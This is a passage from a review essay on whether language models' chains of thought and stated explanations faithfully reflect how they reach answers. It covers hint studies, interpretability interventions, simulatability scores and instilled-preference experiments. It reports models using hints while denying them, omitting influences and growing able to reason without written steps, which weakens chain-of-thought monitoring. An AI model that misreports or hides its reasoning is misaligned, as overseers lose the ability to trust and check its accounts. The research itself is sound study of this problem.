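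Zaman and Srivastava did this for chains of thought that never mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the indirect effect was larger than the direct one on two of the sets. When the hint gave the answer in tags, its effect was mostly direct.

They conclude that researchers have confused unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A chain of thought must compress a computation spread over the whole network into a few sentences, so it leaves things out, but what remains may still describe the reasoning correctly. They also tried changing models' weights to make them forget individual reasoning steps. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step whose removal changed the answer, even though none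 mentioned the hint.

This shows that a chain of thought can omit the professor and still contain something the answer depends on. The indirect effect is weaker evidence, because models sometimes state their answer within the chain. A sentence such as "so the answer is C" can raise the probability of C even if none of the earlier steps mattered.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models would mention the hint if they had more attempts. For each question they generated 128 chains of thought and calculated the chance that at least one out of k would mention it:

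chance of a mention = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of chains that switched to the hinted answer, m is how many of these mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For the professor's opinion, the chance reached almost 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4b-it with 16 attempts. But a model that mentions the professor only 13% of the time would do so at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, which is some comfort to a researcher who can run it repeatedly. A user who reads one answer would usually see nothing about the professor.

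It is still useful to distinguish unfaithful reports from incomplete ones, because denying an influence is a different error from omitting it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models used a hint and wrote "I don't see any hints in this question", which is false however much detail one expects. But an omission can also mislead. If the user would not have trusted an answer that came from a professor's supposed opinion, a report that leaves out the professor conceals the fact that matters most.

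Newer models also need to write down less of their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems without written working even when they would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that the ability to solve problems this way improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes to their architecture. As this ability grows, a missing step in a chain of thought becomes weaker evidence that the model did not take that step.

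### Explanations that come after the answer

A post hoc account is written after the answer, so it cannot affect the answer, even indirectly. If the account omits the hint, the computation that wrote it may have either ignored the hint or used it, and the text doesn't show which.

Young's results show why the omission alone cannot settle this question. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. When the model wrote its reply, the hint and its own remarks about it were already in the text it was continuing, so it had the information. Young calls the omission suppression, but the prompt asked the model only to choose one option, and a short reply would naturally leave out most of the reasoning.

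Eftekharizadeh studied post hoc accounts using 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, each with an expert's hint towards a wrong option, X. The models answered each question and then continued a text that began "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The Qwen models would normally have written a chain of thought at this point, so Eftekharizadeh switched it off.

| Model | Rise in choosing X | Explanations crediting the expert |
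|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

Eftekharizadeh read every explanation that a keyword search had flagged and screened the others for missed mentions of the expert, finding only eight more among 8,464 explanations. In seven of these, the 48-token limit had cut the text off just before the word for the expert. Longer explanations might therefore have mentioned the expert somewhat more often, but not nearly often enough to close the gap between the two columns.

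If the expert's influence caused these mentions, they should be more common when the expert changed the answer. Qwen3-1.7B mentioned the expert in 1.84% of explanations when it had followed the advice and 1.12% when it had resisted. Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern, with 3.12% when it had followed the advice and 16.70% when it had resisted. The prompt asked why the model had chosen X even when it had resisted, so in those cases it was explaining a choice it had not made, like the participants in the choice blindness experiments. Much of Qwen3-8B's higher overall rate comes from these cases, where the mentions cannot be true reports of why it chose X.

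### Looking for the expert's influence inside the network

To find out whether the explanation silently used the expert's statement, Eftekharizadeh intervened in the computation that produced it. The answer stayed fixed at X throughout, so any change had to come from how the model explained the answer. The main measure was the model's probabilities for the first word after "Because":

movement = [(p* − p) · u] / [(p′ − p) · u]

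Here p lists the probabilities of all possible next words when the expert names X, p′ lists them when the expert names a different wrong option, and p* lists them after the intervention. The vector u is the difference between the logarithms of p′ and p, so words count for more when their probability depends strongly on the expert's choice. A movement of 0 means the intervention had no effect in this direction, and 1 means it had as much effect as changing what the expert said.

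Eftekharizadeh tried three kinds of evidence that researchers often use to show that a network relies on certain information. Each had a control that would give a similar result if the content of the expert's statement did not matter.

One approach was to intervene on parts of the network one at a time and see whether a few accounted for most of the expert's effect on the explanation. The control was an equal number of random parts of the same kind, from the same layers. This method had worked on the original decision in a small trial with a differently worded hint, where 24 of 476 parts accounted for 91% of the hint's effect, 2.85 times as much as the random parts. For the explanation, the best parts had 1.85 times the effect of the random ones in the decisive check, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh required. The total effect was also small compared with its variation. Parts of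 the network that help produce fluent text will affect any explanation, so a modest advantage for a few parts is weak evidence about the expert.

Another approach was to copy activations from the decision into the explanation. If the explanation draws on the decision, the effect should depend on whether the expert named X or another option in the run the activations came from. The movements were nearly the same, 0.194 for X and 0.189 for another option, so the 0.194 movement is not evidence that the explanation received information about the expert's choice.

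Eftekharizadeh traced part of the problem to misaligned text, which had put activations for words in the expert's sentence at the positions of other words. After the correction, the difference between the two kinds of copied activations was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. This is indistinguishable from zero, but does not rule out a small effect.

In the last approach, Eftekharizadeh looked for a pattern in the activations that encoded which option the expert had named. Eftekharizadeh compared each model's activations when the expert named different options, and estimated each option's contribution from the differences. The resulting patterns accounted for 94–97% of the variation between such pairs of activations in new questions. Eftekharizadeh then either erased the pattern at the point where the model gave its answer or replaced it with the pattern for a different option.

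Information can be easy to find in a network without having any effect. In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing the pattern had no detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing it had an effect of about 0.0001, or 0.01% of the effect of changing the expert's statement. The largest effect of altering the pattern was 0.0028, in Llama-3.2-3B.

### Why scrambled labels matter

Even a movement of 0.0028 could be meaningful if it came specifically from information about the expert's choice. It was clearly larger than the movement caused by random patterns with the same overall statistics as the model's activations, and many studies would have ended with that comparison.

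The control with scrambled labels is stricter. Eftekharizadeh randomly relabelled the options separately for each question, so that an expert's answer of A might become D in one question and an answer of C might become A in another, and then fitted a new pattern by the same procedure. This pattern contains no reliable information about which option the expert named, but it reflects everything else that the procedure picks up about the activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, it produced 61–76% of the original effect. The fitting procedure can therefore account for most of the movement without any information about the expert's answer.

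The control is imperfect because relabelling each question separately creates several times as many different pairs of options as the original data contained, so the two patterns differ in more than whether the labels are right. But the changes to the activations were similar in size, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that one change was larger than the other.

Eftekharizadeh turned this reasoning into a standard of evidence and fixed it before analysing the final data. The effect of the true pattern must be distinguishable from zero. The control's effect, as a share of the true pattern's effect, is

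R = |effect of the control| / |effect of the true pattern|

and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for R must be below 0.5. The control's effect must also be small in absolute terms, within a tenth of the effect of changing the expert's statement. None of the original three models met the standard with both kinds of control.

Eftekharizadeh later tested Llama-3.2-1B under the same rules, and it did meet the standard in one respect. Replacing the pattern produced a movement of 0.00047, and the scrambled pattern produced only 16–23% as much. The result held in all three repetitions with newly generated controls. Erasing the pattern had no detectable effect.

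This may not show that the explanation used the expert's choice, for two reasons. First, the true pattern changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled one and about twelve times as much as the random one, so its larger effect may only reflect a larger change. Second, the answer under discussion was always X, so having the expert name another option also made the expert disagree with the answer. The model could have responded to that disagreement without using which option the expert named. Even if the explanation did use the choice, a shift of less than 0.05 per cent is far from describing what happened.

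The failures are also limited evidence. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments did not establish a connection. The experiments altered one position in the text, in an early layer, and could have missed information spread over several positions or encoded in a more complicated way. The expert's sentence also remained in the prompt, so the model could still use it through attention after a trace of it was erased at one point.

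For the same reason, a positive result would not have shown privileged access. An outside observer can also read the prompt and may guess that the expert influenced the answer. A model that writes "I followed the expert" could be making the same guess, much as observers guessed that a good academic record would affect ratings of intelligence.

### Influences without steps

If a professor's opinion changes a model's answer from B to C, the model may have copied the letter. It may also have calculated the digit sums and dropped them when they disagreed with the professor, or worked backwards from C to a justification, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the cosine. "I relied on the professor" would be true in all three cases, but "I added the digits" would be true in at most some of them, and the experiment could not show which.

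In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues use different kinds of test for influences and steps. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses their tests and gives examples of both kinds. For influences, a second model reads a chain of thought and tries to identify a hint or other outside factor that affected the response. For steps, it tries to identify which theorems the first model applied to a problem. Success on the theorem test shows that the text reveals a method for solving the problem, but not that the network needed the text to find the solution. Testing that would require altering the text or the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

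Hints are also unusual influences. They are short, explicit and easy to locate in the prompt, while a bias from training may be weaker and leave no phrase for the model to mention. Young cites work by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that chains of thought are also often unfaithful in response to ordinary prompts without hints. Acknowledgement rates for planted hints therefore may not apply to the influences users most want to know about. A model could learn to mention every suspicious sentence in its prompt without becoming any better at reporting other influences.

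## Tests of stated explanations against behaviour

A planted hint is informative only if it changes the model's answer, and the newest models increasingly ignore such hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, reports that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore them reliably and that Anthropic dropped this kind of test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hints still changed many answers in Young's experiments on openly available models, but researchers studying the strongest models need a test that doesn't depend on the model following a bad hint.

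Researchers can test a model's explanation without knowing what happened inside the network, by comparing the explanation with the model's other answers. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and cites the patient's age as the deciding factor. If it makes the same prediction for an otherwise identical patient who is 30 years younger, the explanation was wrong.

### Predicting a model's other answers

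An explanation makes a model simulatable to the extent that it helps an observer predict what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures this in five steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a related question from the same dataset. The new patient usually differs from the first in one or two details.
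3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer the related question.
4. The predictor makes the same prediction after reading the explanation as well.
5. The first model answers the related question.

The predictor's improvement between steps 3 and 4 is the simulatability gain. A predictor that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points, so the paper divides the gain by the largest gain possible. The result is the Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

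NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is its accuracy with it. An NSG of 1 means that the explanations removed every error, 0 means that they didn't help, and a negative value means that they made the predictions worse. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them:

NSG = (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 ≈ 0.347

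GPT-5.2's explanations therefore closed about 35% of the gap between the predictors' original accuracy and perfect prediction.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions and averaged the results over five predictors. The questions were about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees who leave their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average. NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. NSG rose steadily with model size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend with size among the proprietary models.

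NSG also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, some models' explanations made their behaviour harder to predict, and Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%.

Inaccurate explanations account for only part of the remaining errors, because a model that answers the same question differently from one run to the next cannot be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would still reach an NSG of only 77.8%, compared with the measured 35.6%.

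The gain from explanations also depends on the predictor. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. The stronger predictor could apparently work out for itself some of what the weaker one learned from the explanations.

Predictors also tended to expect too many changes. When the first model gave the same answer to both questions, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a different answer 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% of the time with it. The paper treats this as a genuine correction. But any confident defence of an answer might persuade a predictor that the answer will stay the same, even if the defence has nothing to do with how the model decided.

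### Explanations borrowed from another model

To test whether it matters which model wrote the explanation, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with borrowed explanations | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
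| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, models' own explanations were more useful than those borrowed from other models, even stronger ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* presents this as evidence of privileged access. But the borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so another model could have supplied most of the information that a model's explanation gives about its behaviour. Similarly, the observers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment could guess what had affected participants' ratings of intelligence.

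A reasoning model's small remaining advantage may come from drawing on its own chain of thought when it explains itself, but the Gemma 3 models do not write one and still had an advantage. Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may be introspecting or may have learned facts about themselves during training.

The comparison is also less demanding than the one by Morris and colleagues, whose observers saw 100 of a person's choices. The borrowed explanations came from models explaining their own answers. A model that had studied the first model's past answers might have explained them better.

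### Explanations that mislead

The paper calls an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the related answer wrong after reading it. The share of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B, and was 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a vehicle should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle is a respectable reason for staying on course, but it cannot have decided the first answer, because it would have kept the vehicle on course in the second case too. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same on this question.

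The wider results mostly don't support the idea that models hide the influence of sex, race and similar characteristics, though this example might suggest it. In the income questions, misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in sex, race or age, but they were more common when the two differed in education or occupation. In the breast cancer questions, they were about 1.8 times as common when the patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. The researchers conclude that models mainly have trouble putting into words how they use relevant information.

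### Asking for the smallest change

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked models for a more exact kind of explanation. In their example, a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have to be different for the model to predict low risk, and the model answers that a blood pressure of 110 would be enough.

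The answer is valid if the model predicts low risk when it is given the altered case in a new conversation. It is minimal if no smaller change would have the same effect. If the model's verdict changes at 120, an answer of 80 would be valid but would give the doctor little idea of where the threshold is. An answer of 130 would be close to the threshold but invalid, because the model would still predict high risk.

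To find the smallest change that would work, the researchers built datasets small enough to run the model on every possible case. One contained all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education, and the model had to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. The others concerned house prices and heart disease. The researchers then measured how far each valid answer overshot:

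excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Here x is the original case, x′ is the altered case that the model proposes, and x* is the nearest case in which the model's decision is different. The distance d between two cases is the average difference across all their features, with each difference divided by the feature's range.

When the researchers asked seven models only for a change that would reverse the decision, 97.14% of the answers on the income data were valid, but most of the changes were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid answer every time on all three datasets, yet overshot by an average of 16%, 42% and 50% of the distance across the dataset. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the biggest house available, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That answer is correct,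 but anyone could have given it without knowing how o3 values houses.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change instead, the models made changes that were too small, and validity on the income data fell to 36.30%. Across all models and datasets, they found the exact smallest change 14.9% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

Mayne and colleagues found evidence against the idea that the models failed because their decisions were too unstable to have a clear boundary. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid answers remained invalid under every wording. Difficulty comparing distances may explain some models' failures, but not those of o3, which picked the nearest of four cases in all 1,000 trials.

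The third possible explanation was that the models failed to predict their own behaviour. The researchers found no attempt at such prediction in 30 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 70B. The model often wrote as if the decision were made by another system that it could not examine. Instructing it to predict its own response to each candidate raised validity only from 21.44% to 23.34%. The researchers note that training does not normally reward a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

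These results are compatible with the positive NSG scores. Knowing that age counts towards a diagnosis is easier than knowing the age at which the diagnosis would change. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also grouped ages and other numbers into broad ranges, such as 40 to 50 years old, so an explanation could help a predictor without giving an exact threshold. Models seem better at naming the factors in a decision than at stating how much each one mattered.

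Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found weaknesses even in models' reports of which factors influenced their answers. They asked models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to explain their answers on three classification tasks. In one kind of explanation, the model selected parts of the input as important to its answer. These selections largely agreed with human judgements of importance but did not fully match what had driven the model's decision. Randl and colleagues describe these explanations as the model's guess, based on its training data.

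The models' proposals for what would change their answers were also not always valid, but they can be tested. Randl and colleagues had the model generate varied proposals, ran it again on each one, and kept those that did change the answer. On average, this was 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard method for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Users can rely on a proposal that passes this test to describe the model's behaviour, but it is not evidence of self-knowledge, since the test would work equally well on proposals from someone else.

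### Correct statements without the matching skill

The models discussed so far could do the task but had trouble describing how they did it. A model can also explain a task correctly and then fail at it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It explained the scheme correctly, but when it had to complete a poem in that form, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

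Teachers normally take a correct definition as good evidence that a student understands a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this inference works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define a haiku wrongly and also write haikus wrongly.

They express this using a function f, where f(x) = 1 if someone treats x as a correct use of a concept and 0 otherwise. The correct function is f*. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every f that a person might have,

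f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

A person who answers these questions correctly understands the whole concept, but a model may answer them correctly and still misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the researchers asked the model to recognise examples of the concept, produce its own and edit existing ones. The overall failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them.

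Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for recognising examples so that guessing would score 1, so the first figure, 0.55, means that the models were wrong about 27% of the time. The researchers argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they did not measure how well people did on the same tasks. Some of the tasks were hard to judge, such as finding psychological biases in Reddit posts, where the correct answers came from experts' opinions.

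In a further experiment, which needs no answer key, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then had to say, in a separate conversation, which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini about 1.5%. Since o3-mini is a reasoning model from early 2025 and current models are much stronger, the GPT-4o figure is a poor guide to what models do now. It does show that a model's use of a concept can fail to match its definition of that concept.

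In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) found a larger gap in a harder task. The questions came from Harold Hotelling's economic model, in which two firms choose where to locate and what to charge, and customers compare the firms on price plus travel cost. If travel cost grows with the square of the distance, the firms do best to locate as far apart as possible, although moving closer to the customers may seem natural.

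Three of the questions required the models to work backwards from market data, for example to infer a competitor's costs from its prices. Singh scored separately whether an answer identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly. Some prompts asked for the answer in stages, starting by stating the principles. The table gives the number of successes out of 27 answers.

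| Model and prompt | Right principle | Right application |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, plain question | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, in stages | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini, in stages | 7 | 7 |

GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in about 30% of its answers to the plain questions but never applied it correctly. Across five kinds of prompt, it succeeded once in 135 answers. Singh concludes that GPT-5-mini, a newer reasoning model, closed the gap completely when it answered in stages.

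That conclusion is too strong. The totals became equal partly because the model identified the right principle less often. Singh's results also list a gap of 14.8% for this condition, or 4 of 27 answers. This probably means that four answers had the right principle but the wrong application. If so, another four had the right application without the right principle, and only three had both. The samples are small and both models came from OpenAI, so the safest conclusion is that an answer can start with a correct principle without the rest following from it.

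### A wrong rule that fits the model's own choices

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, compared the rules GPT-4 stated with the labels it gave, one decision at a time. They gave it lists of objects such as "medium blue rectangle", labelled according to whether they were "wudsy", a made-up word defined by a hidden rule. For each new group of objects, GPT-4 stated the rule it had inferred and then labelled the objects. The researchers converted the stated rules into computer code to check which labels each one implied.

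For 34 rules that used only "and", "or", "not" and similar connectives, 96.3% of GPT-4's labels agreed with the rule it had just stated. But by the end of the lists, its stated rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of cases. When the hidden rule was "circle and blue", for example, GPT-4 ended with "large and blue", which fitted 85% of the labels it had seen. The gap was wider for rules that compared objects with one another, such as "the same colour as another object in the group". On a sample of these, 95.5% of its labels agreed with its stated rule, but it never found the true rule.

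GPT-4's statements therefore often described its own labelling accurately even though they were false about the objects. Similarly, the six- and seven-year-olds in the block-balancing experiment often described how they were balancing the blocks accurately but were wrong about the blocks themselves.

Loo and colleagues think the stated rule and the labels probably come from a common representation. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 followed its own text when it labelled the objects, since it had already written the rule in the same reply. The high agreement is good evidence that the rule and the labels are connected, but not that GPT-4 can report a rule it has used without writing it down.

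Stating the rule also seems to have changed how GPT-4 did the task. On the last quarter of the objects, its accuracy for the simpler rules was 98.7% when it only labelled the objects and 93.4% when it also had to state a rule. For the rules that compared objects, its accuracy fell from 73.7% to 68.7%. To test how a model uses a rule without stating it, an experimenter would ask for the labels first and the rule afterwards, preferably with a rule they had trained into the model.

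### What successful prediction can establish

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls explanations with an NSG of 1 perfectly faithful. Such explanations would be perfectly informative about the model's answers but could still be wrong about how it reached them. For example, someone who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's false claim that it carried the 1 would correctly predict its answers to other sums that it gets right.

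Related questions can distinguish two procedures only if the procedures give different answers to them. A model that relies on recall, for instance, may fail on longer numbers. If an explanation helps predict such failures, it is better evidence about the steps the model took. Otherwise, a high NSG mainly supports a claim about which facts of a case affect the answer, and in which direction.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, proposes crediting models separately for predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it and explaining it. The paper is about models' accounts of human decisions, and it ranks the three by how much evidence each needs, with explanation needing the most. The same distinctions are useful for models' accounts of their own decisions, although here an account can earn credit for one without earning it for another.

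| Account | Predicts the model's answers | Gives a good reason | Matches the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: it avoids taking active measures | No | Arguably | No |
| GPT-4: a wrong rule for "wudsy" | Usually | No | Unknown |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku: it carried the 1 | Yes | Yes | No |

Wang argues that researchers should credit a model with explanation only if their study specifies what the account is supposed to be right about and uses evidence suited to that target. For the claim "I added the digits", suitable evidence would include a pattern of mistakes that only digit-adding would produce. The study must also rule out weaker alternatives, such as a system that predicts a choice and then attaches a plausible story to it. The borrowed explanations are one such alternative, and they did almost as well as the models' own. Wang also holds that the credit should extend only to the tasks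 that the study tested.

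## Experiments that instil a hidden decision rule

When GPT-4 labelled objects as "wudsy", it could follow a rule it had just written down. Researchers can rule this out by training a rule into a model without ever stating it. They fine-tune the model on choices that all follow the rule, then use new choices to check that it has learned the rule. They then ask the model what rule it follows, in a separate conversation where it can't see any of its choices.

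The researchers know what rule they tried to instil, so they can compare the model's report with it. If they generated the rule at random, general knowledge will not help the model guess it. A hint planted in the prompt is also a known cause, but anyone can read it there, whereas a trained rule exists only in the model's weights.

### Functions and tendencies learned from examples

Two earlier lines of work showed that models can put into words what they have learned only from examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, such as adding 14, or dividing by 3 and rounding down. Each function had a meaningless six-letter name, and the training text never gave its formula. The model could then define most of the functions correctly in code, although it struggled with some of the more complex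 ones. Putting up to 200 examples in the prompt worked less well than fine-tuning. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the model had probably worked out the functions during training, rather than recalling examples and finding the pattern when asked.

In *Tell me about yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) asked models about themselves, whereas a statement such as "This function adds 14" is about a function. They fine-tuned models to prefer risky options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. Lindsey quotes one of their questions, "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?", and the answer, "Risk-seeking". According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model that Betley and colleagues had trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure".

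*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated these experiments on openly available models. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models' self-descriptions matched their training every time for risky choices and 82% of the time for insecure code. But "risky" and "insecure" are very coarse descriptions, and a model picking at random between "risk" and "safety" would be right half the time.

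### A hundred characters with random preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked the models for much more detail. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos and Thor between refrigerators. Each pair of options differed on five attributes. The researchers drew each character's weight for each attribute at random from −100 to 100, so a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

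The training data consisted of 50 choices for each character, or 5,000 in total. Characters always chose the option with the higher weighted sum V, the most complete of the methods that Morris and colleagues fitted to people's choices. The researchers first rescaled the attributes so that those with very different units were comparable. The training data never included the weights.

In a simplified version with two attributes, suppose Macbeth gives floor area a weight (w₁) of −60 and ceiling height a weight (w₂) of 80, so he likes small condos with high ceilings. Floor areas range from 600 to 1,600 square feet and ceilings from 8 to 12 feet, and both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Condo A has 1,400 square feet (0.8) and 11-foot ceilings (0.75), and Condo B has 800 square feet (0.2) and 9-foot ceilings (0.25).

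V(A) = −60 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.75 = −48 + 60 = 12

V(B) = −60 × 0.2 + 80 × 0.25 = −12 + 20 = 8

Macbeth chooses A. If B's ceilings were 9.4 feet high, their rescaled value would be 0.35. B would then score −12 + 28 = 16, and he would choose B.

Someone who saw only these two choices could work out the sign of each weight and their approximate ratio. The first choice implies that 0.6w₁ + 0.5w₂ is greater than 0, because A exceeds B by 0.6 on floor area and by 0.5 on ceiling height. The second implies that 0.6w₁ + 0.4w₂ is less than 0. Both can be true only if w₁ is negative, w₂ is positive, and w₂ is between 1.2 and 1.5 times the size of w₁. The true ratio is 80/60, or about 1.33. Further choices would narrow the range but could not show the absolute size of the weights, because doubling both would leave every choice the same.

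Plunkett and colleagues used a statistical version of this reasoning, called logistic regression, on 50 new choices that each model made for each character. It finds the weights β₁ to β₅ that best fit

log[P(A) / P(B)] = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄ + β₅d₅

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of choosing each option, and d₁ to d₅ are the differences between A and B on the rescaled attributes. The fitted weights correlated 0.84 with the intended ones for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had largely learned the characters' preferences.

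To get the reports, the researchers showed the model two options and asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute in deciding, on a scale from −100 to 100. They told it not to state its decision. They did this ten times for each character, in separate conversations, and averaged the answers. The table shows how closely the reports correlated with the weights that the models' choices implied. The last two rows are for characters who were not in the training data.

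| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained characters, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained characters, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained characters, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on accurate reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

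The first row shows whether models could guess the new weights from general knowledge. The original models had the same general knowledge as the trained ones, but their reports were almost unrelated to the new weights. The trained models' reports must therefore reflect something they acquired in training.

Plunkett and colleagues describe these reports as quantitative, but the correlations alone don't show how precise they were. Suppose a model knew only whether a character liked or disliked each attribute, and reported 100 for every like and −100 for every dislike. For weights spread evenly between −100 and 100, the average size is 50 and the standard deviation is about 57.7, so the correlation between these crude reports and the weights would be

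50 / 57.7 ≈ 0.87

This is higher than any figure in the table. A model could therefore get a correlation of 0.54 or 0.75 with only rough information about each character's likes and dislikes, and none about how strong they were.

### Training on accurate reports

For the third row of the table, the researchers fine-tuned the models again on correct reports for 50 of the characters. They tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. The models had never seen correct reports for the test characters, so they could not have memorised the answers. The correlations are within the range that Morris and colleagues found for people.

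The new characters provide a different check because no one has instilled any weights for them. A model choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, relies on whatever it has already learned about his tastes. Training on reports still raised the correlation for GPT-4o from 0.46 to 0.71. But a model can report correctly here by using common sense. If it has learned that most people want cheap cereal, it may choose the cheap one and also report that price mattered. Common sense could account for all of the original correlation of 0.46.

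The improvement is harder to explain that way, because the examples of correct reports used random weights, which contain no information about ordinary tastes. The models may have learned to consult the preferences they were actually using. They may also have become better at expressing their expectations about a character as numbers. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by asking another model with the same general knowledge to guess the weights.

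*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) also studied preferences that no one had trained into the models. Freedman and Toni gave eight versions of four models choices between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each described by four attributes. A drug, for example, might have high efficacy and low safety. A logistic regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. But when the models named the attribute that had mattered most, they agreed with the regression only 61.0% of the time.

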